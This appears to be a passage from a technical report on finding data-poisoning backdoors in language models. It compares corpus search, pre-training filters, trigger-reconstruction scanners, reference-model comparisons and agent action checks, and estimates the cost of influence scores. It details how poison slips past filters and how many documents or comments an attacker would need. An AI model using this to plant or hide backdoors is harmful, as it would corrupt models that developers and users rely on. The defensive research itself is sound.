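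Gurioli and colleagues compared OLMoTrace's exact matching with two alternatives. The first, fingerprinting, hashes many short, overlapping pieces of each file, keeps a selection of the hashes, and measures how many of them two files share, so changing one name changes only a few of the hashes. The second, their own hybrid method, uses similarity search to pick 100 candidates and then ranks them by fingerprints. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct file, so a method scores 100% if it always ranks that file first and 50% if it always ranks it second.

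| Length of fragment | Exact matching | Fingerprints | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26% | 20% | 11% |
| 30 tokens | 39% | 68% | 69% |
| 60 tokens | 44% | 84% | 90% |
| 120 tokens | 53% | 91% | 95% |
| 480 tokens | 67% | 98% | 99% |

The comparison somewhat favours the alternatives, because only half of their fragments went through the renaming step. But in a separate test their scores fell only gradually as the researchers renamed more, so the difference in renaming can't account for most of the gap. Exact matching was still the best of the three for very short fragments, so it suits an investigator searching for a short, fixed trigger. The hybrid would be more useful for finding altered copies of a known poisoned document. A planted comment of 50 tokens is long enough for the hybrid to work fairly well, at least among 100,000 files, though a comment makes up a much smaller part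 of a web page than these fragments did of their files.

When Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase poisoned pages, most of the planted claims about a company survived, but in new words. An exact search for the original claim would miss most of those pages. Similarity search might find them, along with every unpoisoned page about the same company. If developers rewrite their corpus before training, investigators should at least search the rewritten version, since that is what the model was trained on.

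Ordinary words cause a different problem, because the search works but returns too much. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that also appears in one clean document in 10,000. The search then finds 1.5 million clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones, and about one result in 6,000 is poisoned. Adding a second condition can help a great deal. If the planted behaviour is a switch to German, the investigator can keep only the pages where German text follows the phrase. If one clean page in 1,000 meets that condition, 1,500 clean pages remain and precision rises to

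250 / 1,750 ≈ 14%

which is few enough for a small team to read. But this requires knowing how the behaviour appears in the documents as well as what the trigger is. It is also a realistic worry, since ordinary trigger text worked much better than a rare string in Hu and colleagues' agents. And if the trigger is a writing style or a circumstance, there may be no phrase to look up.

The most serious objection is that the trigger may not be in the corpus. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appears in its training data. They developed this technique, which they call indirect data poisoning, so that the owner of a dataset could prove that somebody had trained a model on it.

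They pretrained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. For the largest model, that is under 500,000 tokens, similar to the 420,000 in the 250-document experiments. They then gave each model the secret prompt and counted how often the tokens of the secret response were among its 20 most likely predictions. For a model that had never trained on the poison, the chance is 20 in about 49,000 for each token. The largest model did so much better that the probability of getting its result by luck was about 1 in 10^55. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean models on standard tests.

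An exact search for the full secret prompt would therefore find nothing, even though the poison was in the corpus and had worked. BM25 might still find some of it, because a sample of poisoned text printed in the paper shares a few unusual words with the secret text. Influence scores may have an advantage because they don't depend on shared words, but Bouaziz and colleagues tested neither BM25 nor influence scores.

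The attack in this study was limited. The secret responses were at most 10 random tokens long, and being among the 20 most likely predictions is a much lower bar than producing the response. The researchers didn't test whether the effect survives fine-tuning. An ordinary quality classifier also rated every poisoned text as low quality, so a developer who ran it before training could have removed them all without knowing the secret prompt.

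## The case for screening before training

Screening before training doesn't require a known trigger or a bad output from the model. The quality classifier that Bouaziz and colleagues tried caught poison that a search for the secret prompt would have missed. Removing a document before training also prevents it from ever affecting the model.

Screening should also take less computing power than tracing, after which the developer may have to retrain the model. Screening adds a step to a process that already handles every document, and it benefits every later model trained on the same corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to keep a 6.9-billion-parameter model from learning about biology with possible uses in weapons. Its classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

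### What each kind of screening can detect

Quality filters remove poison only if it is also poor text. Perplexity filters are a little closer to a security check. A language model scores each document, and the developer discards those it finds hardest to predict. Suppose half of a document is ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20 and the other half is random tokens with a perplexity of 50,000. Because perplexity depends on the average loss, the whole document has a perplexity of

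√(20 × 50,000) = 1,000

which is far above normal. The poisoned documents in the 250-document experiments contained long runs of gibberish, so a perplexity filter should catch them easily. It has much less to work with when the poison is fluent.

Near-duplicate detection finds documents that repeat one another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical system, which first removes exact copies by hash. It then breaks each remaining document into short overlapping runs of tokens, turns these into a compact signature, and groups documents with similar signatures. Finally, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document in a group into another. If the two are close enough, it removes the one from the lower-priority source. An attacker who posts the same page 250 times would end up with one copy in the corpus, and the system would probably remove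 a doctored copy of a reputable article and keep the original.

Searching for duplicates only finds poisoned documents if their wording is similar. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) shows that documents with different wording can have the same effect on training, and that this happens more as models become more capable. A set of poisoned documents could therefore teach one behaviour without any two of them counting as duplicates.

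Developers build classifiers to detect particular content. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their pretraining data in two stages. They first checked each document for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking, and the rest went to a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples. A developer looking for poison has no such list of terms, because a trigger can be almost anything, and a classifier trained on known attacks may not recognise a new one.

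Other checks examine a document's source rather than its wording. Developers can favour trusted sites and give anonymous text less weight, as Hu and colleagues suggest, but this helps little when the poison is a comment on a trusted site. People who run poisoning tools sometimes announce them, which makes a blocklist easier to compile. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang group behind the 2024 attack) found 564 distinct documents from three such tools in Common Crawl. Reddit users had publicly posted the addresses of all three tools.

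Hashes stop attackers who buy an expired domain and replace its images, but they also reject harmless changes. When Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million images after five years, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images. For a text corpus, a hash can show that a page hasn't changed since the crawl, but the page may have been poisoned before then.

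Carlini and colleagues also proposed two defences against edits timed to catch a Wikipedia snapshot, one of which is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a malicious edit would be live for about a tenth of that period and would have roughly a 10% chance of being copied. The fairest comparison is probably with the 32% of reversions that take more than an hour, because an attacker could time an edit to within roughly an hour. The team's own estimate of the success rate for well-timed edits today is lower, at 6.5%, but it was deliberately cautious.

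The other proposal is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in that time. Editors undo about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the hold would cut the vandalism left in the snapshot to a fifth. Neither defence would work for the web as a whole, because most pages have no editors watching for vandalism and no trusted earlier version to compare with.

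### Tests against planted text

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the filters developers actually use. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found errors in 68%. The team then rebuilt four published filtering pipelines and measured how much of the material survived, alongside real text and code:

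| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM | StarCoder2 (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered web pages or code | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 95.0% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% | not tested |

The code pipeline removed 6.4% of the poison and 5.0% of ordinary files, so it detected poison barely better than chance. For text, DCLM removed a high share of the poison, but it also removed 99.8% of the ordinary pages. The text pipelines' decisions depended mostly on the format of Poison Fountain's output, which resembles technical documentation, rather than on its errors.

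Poison Fountain's effect on models is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from three published attacks that work. These targeted a review classifier, a code-completion model and a chatbot's preference training. The survival rates of poisoned texts and their clean originals never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often. Poisoned reviews survived slightly less often because of a perplexity filter, which published pipelines leave out. Developers who follow those pipelines therefore lack the most obvious defence against the gibberish attack.

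A perplexity filter would not stop fluent poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests one on poisoned examples hidden in data advertised as improving a model's benchmark scores. With false positives limited to 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two, worse than picking examples at random. The poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones. In two of the datasets, a randomly chosen poisoned example had lower perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one more than 90% of the time, so flagging unusually predictable text might have worked. But a developer would have to know in advance to look for predictable text, and much good writing is predictable too.

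Looking for unusual examples of any kind did somewhat better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and set several anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the total. The best settings caught about 40% of the poisoned examples, but many caught none.

A filter designed to find poison can do far better, at least on images with captions. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one that removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones across 19 attacks. It removed at least 90% of the poisoned examples in every attack, while three other filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. Some of this success may not carry over to web text, because a filter can compare a caption with its image, and a web page has no equivalent pair.

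| Test | Material | Share of poison removed | Share of clean material removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | code | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | fine-tuning examples | 0% to 2.8% | up to 5% |
| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | fine-tuning examples | 0% to 40% | about 2% |
| *TraceGuard* | images with captions | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | pretraining text | 100% | not reported |

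The last row is the only one in which the poison made up a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. Its result is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, since a classifier that rates half the web as low quality could also catch all the poison. Bouaziz and colleagues also measured the poison's perplexity but gave no figure for clean text to compare it with. The conditions in the other tests were all very different from those in the example corpus. In the crowdsourcing test, for instance, about one example in 50 was poisoned, more than a million times the rate of 250 documents in 15 billion.

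In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned data that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. However, this was fine-tuning data, and the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

### Does a filter need near-perfect recall?

Hu and colleagues argue that poison filters "need to have near-perfect recall". Their main reason is that an attack may need only a small, nearly constant number of documents, so it could still succeed if a filter misses a few. They add that their poison reads like ordinary prose and gives a filter little to detect. This makes high recall harder to reach but doesn't change how much recall a developer needs. They conclude that checking an agent's commands before they run is a more practical defence.

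Removing only some of the poisoned documents can still defeat an attack. A filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, so it would probably have been enough. In Hu and colleagues' own experiments, cutting the rare-string poison for a 4-billion-parameter agent from about 500,000 documents to 50,000, as a filter with 90% recall would, reduced the planted action from 20.0% of prompts to 0.8%. But each figure comes from a single run, so a developer could not count on the same drop every time.

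A few missed documents also seem to matter when a filter targets an ordinary subject. *DETER* (2026), which compares ways to keep medical knowledge out of a model, cites a 2025 study by Shilov and others in which models quickly got better at predicting text on a filtered subject once even a few documents on it got past the filter.

The stronger argument for Hu and colleagues' position is that an attacker can respond to a filter by planting more. If the filter misses each document independently, the number that survive is on average

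survivors = planted documents × (1 − recall)

For 250 poisoned documents to survive the new filter, the attacker must plant 2,500 if the filter's recall is 90% and 25,000 if it is 99%. The last column below adds the losses from ordinary extraction and filtering, assuming that the new filter works independently of the ordinary ones. It uses the estimate by Graf and colleagues that 0.13% of attempts on random crawled pages succeed and 3.4% of those pages take comments.

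| Recall of the poison filter | Documents that must reach it | Comments the attacker must post |
|---|---|---|
| No poison filter | 250 | about 6,500 |
| 90% | 2,500 | about 65,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | about 650,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | about 6.5 million |

Hu and colleagues are right in the sense that a filter with recall below 100% can't rule out an attack. But each tenfold cut in the filter's misses means ten times as much work for the attacker, and posting 650,000 comments without any site's moderators noticing would be very hard. Even imperfect screening could therefore make the attack too difficult for many people who might otherwise try it.

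The arithmetic holds only if the filter's misses are independent, and in practice they probably aren't. Filters respond to features of the text, and documents written for one attack tend to share features. An average recall of 90% might mean that a filter catches 90% of the documents in every attack, or that it catches every document in nine attacks out of ten and none in the tenth. If an attacker plants 250 documents, the first filter leaves about 25, which is too few to work in the experiments. The second has a one-in-ten chance of leaving all 250, and planting more doesn't improve the attacker's chances of getting past it.

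Adding a second filter may help less than expected. Two independent filters, each with 90% recall, would together miss only 1% of the poison. But if both detect poison by its clumsy writing, they will miss the same well-written documents, and their combined recall will stay close to 90%.

Shared features can also help the defender. A set of 25,000 poisoned documents is more likely than a set of 250 to contain near-duplicates or to come from a few busy accounts. Once one document is confirmed, a text search can find others that the filter missed.

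A developer can't measure recall on real poison without knowing where it is, but could plant harmless test documents and count how many the filter catches. A filter with 99% recall would catch all of 300 test documents only about 5% of the time:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If it catches all 300, the developer can be fairly confident that its recall is above 99% for documents of that kind. An attacker's documents may be of a different kind, so the developer should repeat the test with as many known types of poison as possible.

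### What false positives cost the corpus

Wrongly flagging 5% of clean documents would remove 750 million of them from the example corpus, or about 750 billion tokens. Experiments with subject filters suggest that a model can tolerate losing that much data. The stronger version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained enough of the listed terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result after a keyword filter for text about AI flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

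Both experiments replaced the removed text with more of what remained, so every model trained on the same amount of data. The results therefore apply best to developers with text to spare. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests don't measure. *Alignment Pretraining* describes its keyword filter as probably unsuitable for commercial use.

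The share of the corpus that a filter discards rises steeply as a developer aims for higher recall. For *DETER*'s medical filter, the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. To remove 99% of them, the researchers had to discard 20% of all tokens, and fewer than half of the discarded documents were medical. In the example corpus, 20% is 3 trillion tokens. Medicine is fairly easy to recognise, so a filter for fluent poison would probably have to discard even more to reach the same recall.

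False positives also tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of writing. The rule that removed most of the Poison Fountain text, which requires most words to contain a letter, removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation. A model trained on the filtered corpus could therefore know less about software than the overall percentage suggests.

A developer can reduce the damage by removing passages instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Removing passages suits planted comments even better, because the rest of the page is harmless. If a filter wrongly flagged one 50-token comment on each of 750 million pages, removing only the comments would discard 37.5 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the example corpus,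 compared with 5% for removing the whole pages. The developer could then lower the threshold and catch more of the poison, if the filter can pick out the right passage.

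## The case for examining the model first

Influence scores and text search both need a query, and a well-made backdoor gives investigators nothing to use as one until somebody enters the trigger. A filter doesn't need a query, but it has to detect poisoned documents when nobody knows what they look like.

The remaining place to look is the finished model. It can only respond to a trigger it can detect, so its parameters must hold some record of the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned. The model is also much smaller than the corpus, and a developer can prompt it as often as necessary. If prompting reveals the trigger, an exact search for it in the corpus takes a fraction of a second.

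There is good evidence that models represent their triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But they already knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it.

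Working without triggered prompts is much harder. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, researchers searched for internal changes that make a model take the planted action, then tried to interpret those changes. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and it requires knowing what the planted action is.

A developer also can't find the trigger simply by asking the model. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prompted two backdoored models to name their own triggers and scored the guesses from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the real ones. Both models scored 0. They had been trained to produce the behaviour when they saw the trigger, and language models often can't reverse this kind of link. Further training on reversed examples raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042, even when the researchers counted the best of 200 guesses.

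Reinforcement learning worked far better. The model proposed triggers, and a program added each one to ten test prompts and rewarded the model for triggers that set off the bad behaviour. After a short period of training, the model suddenly began to name its trigger. However, the program must recognise the bad behaviour, so the developer has to guess its type in advance. For example, a search for triggers that unlock harmful answers would never reward a trigger that makes the model write in German.

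### Reconstructing a trigger step by step

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible triggers of just five tokens is

32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used memorisation to shorten the search. Language models can repeat parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study repeated poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The researchers built a four-step scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

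1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model write what follows. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to get varied text. Depending on the model and task, an average of 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger.
2. It looks for recurring fragments. After removing duplicates, it groups outputs that share short strings of characters, keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
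3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the sequences by how the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and compares the model's answers with and without them.

The ranking in the third step uses a score that is lower for more suspicious candidates. Leaving out some small corrections, it is

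score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the normal answer

where a, b and c are fixed weights. Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. For a real trigger this is surprisingly low, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

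entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If 20 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 20, or about 3.0. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the output almost certain, so entropy has the largest weight when the scanner looks for such replies.

To confirm a fixed reply, the scanner asks 24 unrelated questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it flags any candidate that more than doubles the share of code with security flaws.

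### What the scanner recovered

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor, or 88%, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models with the harder insecure-code backdoor. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Two earlier scanners had lower detection rates on every model family in the comparison.

In three of the five fixed-reply failures, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted reply above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the largest group of fragments. The false-positive rate is less certain, because 13 clean models are not many. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time:

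0.8^13 ≈ 0.055

A developer who has the corpus could rule out a false alarm with fairly little effort by looking up the candidate and reading some of the documents that contain it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped at the trigger, since they assumed that the investigator has only the model. Their list of recovered strings gives a good idea of how well a search of the corpus would go next. For the 36 fixed-reply models, the best candidates were as follows:

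| Recovered string | Models | Likely result of an exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger, sometimes with a stray character | 27 | all the poisoned documents |
| Part of the trigger | 4 | all the poisoned documents, plus any others with that part |
| Trigger followed by other text | 3 | few or none, until the investigator shortens it |
| Almost entirely different text | 2 | none |

A string that only approximates the trigger can still set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This makes it easier to show that a model is poisoned, but the approximate string may not appear in any poisoned document. The investigator can also search the corpus for any passage in the sampled text that the model has memorised word for word.

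### When the model doesn't repeat the poison

These test models were unusually likely to repeat their poison. Half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, about 1,300 out of 2,600 for the fixed-reply task, and the researchers trained them until they stopped improving. In the example corpus, one document in 60 million is poisoned. If a model's samples matched the proportions of the corpus, the chance of seeing any poisoned document in 510 samples would be about

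510 / 60,000,000 ≈ 1 / 118,000

The developer could expect to see one poisoned document only if memorisation made such documents more than 100,000 times as common in the samples as in the corpus. The scanner needs several, because it looks for fragments that recur. Its prompt is also unsuitable, because it consists of the markers that precede a user's message. These come from fine-tuning data, so they would mostly draw out fine-tuning text, which is clean if the attacker poisoned only the web.

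Sampling can also fail when the poison is in the fine-tuning data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) drew 512 unprompted samples from a model whose backdoor responds to users who write obsessively about a series of novels. About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. At that rate, about 26 of the samples would have contained it too. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about one of the books, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

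Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner. They used one sampling setting instead of 510, stopped each sample after 30 tokens, and didn't run the later steps. But a trigger that consists of a subject and a tone has no fixed wording, so the search for recurring fragments would probably have worked poorly even with more samples. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) points out a similar problem with backdoors that respond to a type of task, such as summarising. Methods that reconstruct triggers look for a word or sequence of words, but here the task itself sets off the planted behaviour.

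Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with a reference model believed to be clean. They fine-tune the reference until its internal activity matches the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then give both models new prompts and measure how much they disagree:

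disagreement = sum over layers of (1 − cosine of the angle between the two models' activity)

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. For the backdoor about the novels, a group that only mentioned the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger. Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal. The method also ranked the one relevant sample second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

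This method produces a ranked list of subjects related to the trigger, which a person must then interpret. It works only if the test prompts come close to the trigger, and the researchers had written a few of the prompt groups by hand so that they would. The method is unlikely to lead to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects.

Knowing the subject still narrows the search considerably. Suppose one page in 20,000 in the example corpus is about the novels. If all 250 poisoned documents are also about them, the developer has 750,000 pages to examine instead of 15 billion, and one in 3,000 is poisoned. That is too many pages for people to read, but few enough for slower methods, such as having a language model check each one.

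The need for a clean reference model is a more serious limitation when the poison is in the pretraining corpus. Sun and colleagues look for text that keeps appearing in a fine-tuned model's answers but never in those of its base model. If the poison entered during pretraining, the base model has it too. A developer could use another company's model as the reference, and Haselhorst and colleagues found that their method still works across model families, though less well. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect and random order scores about 0.28, the scores for two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the reference came from another family.

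A borrowed model may also have been trained on the same poisoned pages, since many developers use Common Crawl. Both models could then respond to the trigger in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal it. An older model whose training data predates the attack would be a safer reference, but the developer may not know when the attack happened.

### Can anyone tell a backdoor from a natural pattern?

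Each of these methods relies on an assumption about the backdoor. The scanner, for instance, relies on the model having memorised a fixed trigger that sharply changes its output. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, a study of image classifiers, that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

1. A backdoor teaches a model to connect a pattern in the input with a certain output.
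2. Ordinary data teaches connections of the same kind. Adding antlers to a picture of another animal makes some classifiers more likely to call it a deer, although nobody planted that link.
3. An attacker can use a pattern that already occurs naturally. The researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the correct label in place. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier towards "cat".
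4. Statistical methods for finding planted data depend on knowing what clean data looks like, for example that it follows a bell curve. Nobody has such a description of natural images.

Someone who knows nothing about the clean data or the attack therefore cannot tell a backdoor from a natural feature. The premises seem at least as plausible for the web, where a standard notice on bilingual sites could easily teach a model to switch to German after a certain phrase.

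But the conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because a developer usually has information from outside the text, such as who published a page and when. Some behaviours also need fixing whatever their origin. If a phrase makes an agent run a dangerous command, the developer will want to find the documents responsible even if nobody meant them as an attack.

For their own detector, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be how well models perform, on average, on examples with a certain feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the benefit of one more:

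strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A working backdoor must be strong at some point, because performance starts low and ends high. The assumption is that, at a chosen fraction of the poisoned examples, the backdoor is stronger than any other feature in the same number of examples.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. For each of eight attacks, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets, usually half of the images, and estimated how much each image affected the result for every other image. They then looked for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another. After they removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in one case) and retrained, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%.

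The assumption failed at first for one attack that poisoned 5% of the images. Half of the poisoned images were enough to teach the model the backdoor fully, so adding another made no difference and its measured strength was close to zero. Using random subsets of 30% instead of 50% fixed this.

The same difficulty would arise with poisoned documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents failed to create a backdoor and 250 succeeded, so the backdoor must gain most of its strength between those numbers. If an attacker plants 1,000, a random half of the corpus contains about 500, and the backdoor would again look weak. A developer who doesn't know how many documents the attacker planted would have to try several subset sizes.

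A web corpus also contains a huge number of natural features that appear in about 250 documents, including obscure people, software error messages and standard legal clauses. Many of them probably have effects as strong as a backdoor's. For example, a model that sees the opening words of a repeated legal clause may predict the rest with near certainty. The 250 poisoned documents could well form one of the stronger features of their size, but there is little reason to expect it to be the strongest. Khaddaj and colleagues would reply that a stronger natural feature would make a better backdoor, so a detector should find it first. That is reasonable for someone studying a model's weaknesses, but an investigator looking for the poison could have to read thousands of harmless clauses first.

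Even the detector's results on images would be too imprecise at this scale. At best, a randomly chosen poisoned image scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 95.5% of the time. At that rate, an average of 4.5% of the clean documents in the example corpus, or 675 million, would rank above each poisoned one.

### Checking what an agent does

A developer could try to block an agent's planted action without knowing the trigger. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than finding the poisoned data, because the agent must eventually issue a command whatever the trigger is. They suggest running agents in a restricted environment with as few permissions as possible, allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones, and using a classifier to check each action before it runs. Blocking the action is especially helpful when the trigger is ordinary text, since removing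 that text from users' requests would make the agent less useful.

An action check can also supply the missing query. Suppose an agent takes the planted action on half of the prompts that contain the trigger, and a check misses 1% of these actions at random. Over 200 prompts with the trigger, the expected results are

200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 action that gets through

200 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 99 actions that the check blocks

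The developer would therefore probably have many blocked commands to examine before one succeeded, each with a prompt that contains the trigger. Comparing the prompts could reveal what they have in common, and the developer could then search the corpus for it. This requires records of blocked actions and works less well if the check always misses the same kind of command.

A check for dangerous commands would miss some planted behaviour. A model that praises one company or gives false medical advice does its damage in ordinary text, without running a command. The check would also miss a coding agent that inserts subtle flaws, because writing code is what the agent is supposed to do.

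The poisoned documents also stay in the corpus, so the next model trained on it may learn the same backdoor. If the developer releases the model for download, every user has to set up their own checks, and some won't.

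## What it costs to score trillions of tokens

People often dismiss influence scores as a way to find poisoned documents in a corpus because of the resources they require. A developer must compute a gradient for every document, store the results, and read them back for each query.

### One gradient for every document

A model processes a token with about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes about four more. One gradient pass over a corpus therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens, which for an 8-billion-parameter model and the example corpus is

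6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

Training does the same calculation on the same text, so scoring every document costs roughly as much as training the model once.

Measured times agree with this estimate. *LoRIF* describes a gradient pass with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model over 2.2 million examples of up to 1,024 tokens, which took about 68 hours on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. The example corpus has about 6,800 times as many documents, of similar length, so the same pass would take

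6,800 × 68 ≈ 460,000 hours

or 53 years on one processor and 19 days on 1,000 of them. The larger Olmo 3 model took 47 days to train on a similar number of processors.

An investigator with a single backdoor to trace could keep the query's gradient in memory during the pass, score each document as soon as its gradient is computed, and then discard the document's gradient. The scores for all 15 billion documents would fit in 60 gigabytes. But every new batch of queries would need another full pass, and investigators usually want to try a different query after seeing the first results.

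*LoRIF* gives a small example of this trade-off, using GPT-2 and 233,000 training sequences. EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients each time, stored about 2 gigabytes and took 20 hours to answer a batch of 487 queries. LoGRA, an older method that stores compressed gradients, needed about 600 gigabytes but answered the same batch in three and a half minutes. EK-FAC was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.39 between its predictions and the results of retraining on random halves of the data, compared with 0.31 for LoGRA.

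A developer who planned ahead might avoid the separate pass, because training computes gradients anyway. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes software that captures these gradients while a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trains, without changes to the training program. Gradients saved during training could also be better evidence, since they date from when the model was still learning the backdoor. However, the accuracy tests in *dattri-LLM* cover only 50 training sequences at a time, and the developer would have to store gradients for the whole corpus before knowing whether anyone had attacked it.

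### Storing the gradients and reading them back

An uncompressed gradient from an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of 15 billion documents would take 240 million terabytes, so the gradients must be compressed.

TrackStar's projection cuts each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Chang and colleagues needed 87 terabytes for the 365 million passages of C4, or about 240 kilobytes per passage. At the same size per document, the example corpus needs

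87 TB × 15 billion / 365 million ≈ 3,600 TB

or 3.6 petabytes. The text itself is about 70 times smaller.

To answer a query, a program has to read all of this and compare each stored gradient with the query's. The comparison takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, a few seconds' work for one processor. Reading takes much longer. At 100 gigabytes per second, it takes

3.6 million GB / 100 GB per second = 36,000 seconds, or 10 hours

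That speed requires reading from many disks in parallel. The server in *LoRIF* read stored gradients at a little over 2 gigabytes per second, and at that rate one query would take more than two weeks.

Batching spreads the time spent reading stored gradients across many queries. Once a gradient is in memory, comparing it with 1,000 queries takes little more work than comparing it with one, so a 10-hour read comes to 36 seconds per query. Batching doesn't change the scores, so it doesn't reduce recall. It is particularly useful for investigating backdoors because the investigator can include many prompts, each with and without the trigger.

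### How LoRIF shrinks the index

*LoRIF* reduces storage by approximating each document's gradient. Within one layer of a model, the gradient is a matrix. For a single token, this matrix is exactly the product of one column of numbers and one row. A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' matrices, so one column and one row can only approximate it, but they take far less space than the full matrix.

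In the smaller of *LoRIF*'s two main settings for Olmo 3, projection reduces a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs to a 32-by-32 matrix. Storing the matrix takes 1,024 numbers, while storing one column and one row takes 64. The reduction is larger for layers of other shapes and is about 20-fold overall.

This is a rough approximation. For the Olmo model, the column and row preserve only 31% to 39% of the gradient's size, measured by the sum of its squared entries. But the space saved allows a less severe projection, which improves accuracy more in the experiments than storing extra columns and rows does. *LoRIF* also simplifies the Hessian by keeping only its few hundred main directions in each layer, because the full matrix would not fit in memory at the larger projection sizes.

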